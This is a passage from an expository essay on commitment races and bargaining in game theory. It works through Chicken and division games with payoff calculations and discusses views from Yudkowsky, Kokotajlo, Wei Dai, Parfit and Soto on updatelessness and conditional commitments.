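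This depends on Ann being able to make Ben look. If they used a device that confirms a program only when both of them have submitted the same text, Ben could avoid being shown proof of an unfair program by refusing to submit it. Similarly, a driver in Chicken could put on a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. But the blindfold is also a commitment, and it works only if the other driver notices it before throwing out his wheel.

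### Refusing to give in

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to a commitment. He considers a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If he thinks $5 each is fair and someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages less than $5, so demanding $6 doesn't pay, even if they commit to the demand earlier.

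Suppose two players are dividing $10, and both get nothing if one refuses the other's demand. If a player accepts a demand for $6 with probability 0.8, the person making it averages $4.80 and he averages $3.20. That is $0.80 less than he would get by always accepting. The policy therefore benefits him only if it deters enough people from making the demand.

Suppose a share *y* of the people he meets will read his policy and ask for only $5 if he is going to resist. The rest have already committed to demanding $6 from everyone. Resisting earns him 5*y* + 3.2(1 − *y*) on average, which is more than the $4 he gets by giving in if *y* is above 4/9. This comparison assumes that people who know he will give in still ask for only $6, which favors giving in. If they asked him for $9, resisting would earn him more once *y* was above 1/6.

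In Chicken, Ann loses more by refusing. To stop a committed Ben from averaging more than 2, she would have to go straight at least one time in eleven, which would lower her own average from 1 to about 0.18.

The reply is therefore right about counterparties who look before they commit. But someone who committed without looking, because most people give in and the commitment seemed worthwhile, can't be deterred this way. He may have made a reasonable bet about the people he would meet and lost, rather than being stupid as Yudkowsky's description suggests.

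Parfit described the same weakness in 1984. A man on a desert island has a bomb and forces his only companion to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The companion makes himself into someone who visibly ignores threats, and the threats stop. One day the man with the bomb forgets this and makes his usual threat to get a coconut. The companion refuses, and the bomb kills them both. As with the man who took the drug, Parfit judges that it was rational for the companion to change himself but not to refuse.

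Yudkowsky's policy limits the damage when people disagree about what is fair. If Ann demands eight slices of the pie and Ben thinks six each is fair, he accepts with a probability just under three quarters. On average, she gets almost six slices, he gets almost three, and about a quarter of the pie is lost. Two agents who had bound themselves to fight would lose all of it.

But the policy doesn't determine whose idea of fairness should prevail. Ben could go further and punish people for thinking their fair share is eight slices, and Ann could punish him for thinking his is six. Each would be using the reasoning Yudkowsky recommends to try to shape the other's policy.

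Kokotajlo largely accepts Yudkowsky's account of how a rational agent would behave, but replies that his own argument concerns agents who always choose the best response to what they have learned. People may build AGIs of that kind, he says, because standard decision theory recommends choosing that way. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, is less sure that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky concedes that he has described properties a solution should have but hasn't derived one from first principles.

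### Committing before one knows enough

An early commitment can also go wrong when nobody is racing. Suppose Ben's steering has a 20% chance of failing by accident before he and Ann reach each other, which would make his car go straight. If Ann commits to going straight before she knows whether it has failed, she averages 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. If she waits to find out, she can swerve when it has failed and play the ordinary game when it hasn't, averaging 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.72.

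Ann can also learn about Ben by thinking about him, and this may leave her worse off. Suppose she works out that he will go straight. Her best response is to swerve, which gives her a payoff of 1. If Ben foresaw that she would work this out and swerve, he had good reason to go straight. She might have done better by committing before she thought about him at all.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that even an updateless agent, who keeps to the policy she judged best before her observations, faces this trade-off. She can still learn, but she has to decide in advance which of her actions will depend on what she learns, using initial beliefs that may be wrong.

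For example, suppose each driver initially thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will commit to going straight. Committing then has an expected payoff of 3 − 11 × 0.05 = 2.45, compared with about 1.86 for waiting. Both drivers therefore commit, and each gets −8. Each followed the policy that was best according to their initial beliefs. They could have avoided the crash by changing their moves in response to what they saw on the road, but each expected that policy to do worse on average.

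An updateless agent can choose a policy of updating in the ordinary way if that would be better, so she should do at least as well as an agent who always updates, as measured by her own initial beliefs. She may still do worse in the world she is actually in, especially if she began with mistaken beliefs about the other agents or left out some possibility altogether.

Other agents can also exploit an agent that always updates, because it will adapt to whatever they do. Soto sees a range of intermediate policies that update on some things and not others, and he doubts that any simple rule will determine which. He also thinks that agents who start from different beliefs may choose differently, so intelligence may not be enough for them to coordinate.

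An agent can still be careful about what it learns first. Kokotajlo suggests that it could keep studying bargaining and cooperation in general while putting off detailed thought about what hostile agents are likely to commit to. This would help if it found a good bargaining policy before it learned too much about its opponents. He also recalls that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

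### Conditional commitments

Ann could avoid some of the trouble with Ben's steering by committing to go straight unless it has failed. If he sees this commitment and his steering works, he swerves. With this commitment, she averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, more than she would get by waiting or by committing unconditionally.

However, Ben may respond to the condition by removing his own steering wheel. Ann would then swerve, leaving her with 1 and him with 3. She needs a condition that covers accidents but not sabotage, and a way to tell the two apart. A conditional commitment lets her use what she learns later, as long as Ben can't control or fake that information.

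Commitments can achieve more when they depend on what the other player has committed to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* proves a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for one-shot games in which players can make voluntary commitments. In Chicken, for example, each driver could commit to swerving if the other has made the same commitment, and to going straight otherwise. If both do this, they get 2 each. A driver who didn't would get 1 by swerving and −8 by going straight, so neither gains by changing.

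The theorem also covers outcomes in which one driver gets nearly 3 and the other little more than 1, so it doesn't determine which commitment the drivers should make. A mismatch is also much more dangerous here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copy-matching programs with slightly different texts both defect and get 1 each, whereas two drivers whose commitments differ in the same trivial way crash.

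They might therefore agree on what will happen if their commitments clash. Suppose they install a brake that operates only when both go straight and raises the crash payoff from −8 to −1. If each still goes straight 10% of the time, their average rises from 1.9 to 1.97. But a milder crash makes going straight more tempting. In the new game's equilibrium with randomisation, each goes straight a third of the time and averages only 1.67. The brake is sure to help only if the drivers also commit to driving as if it weren't there.
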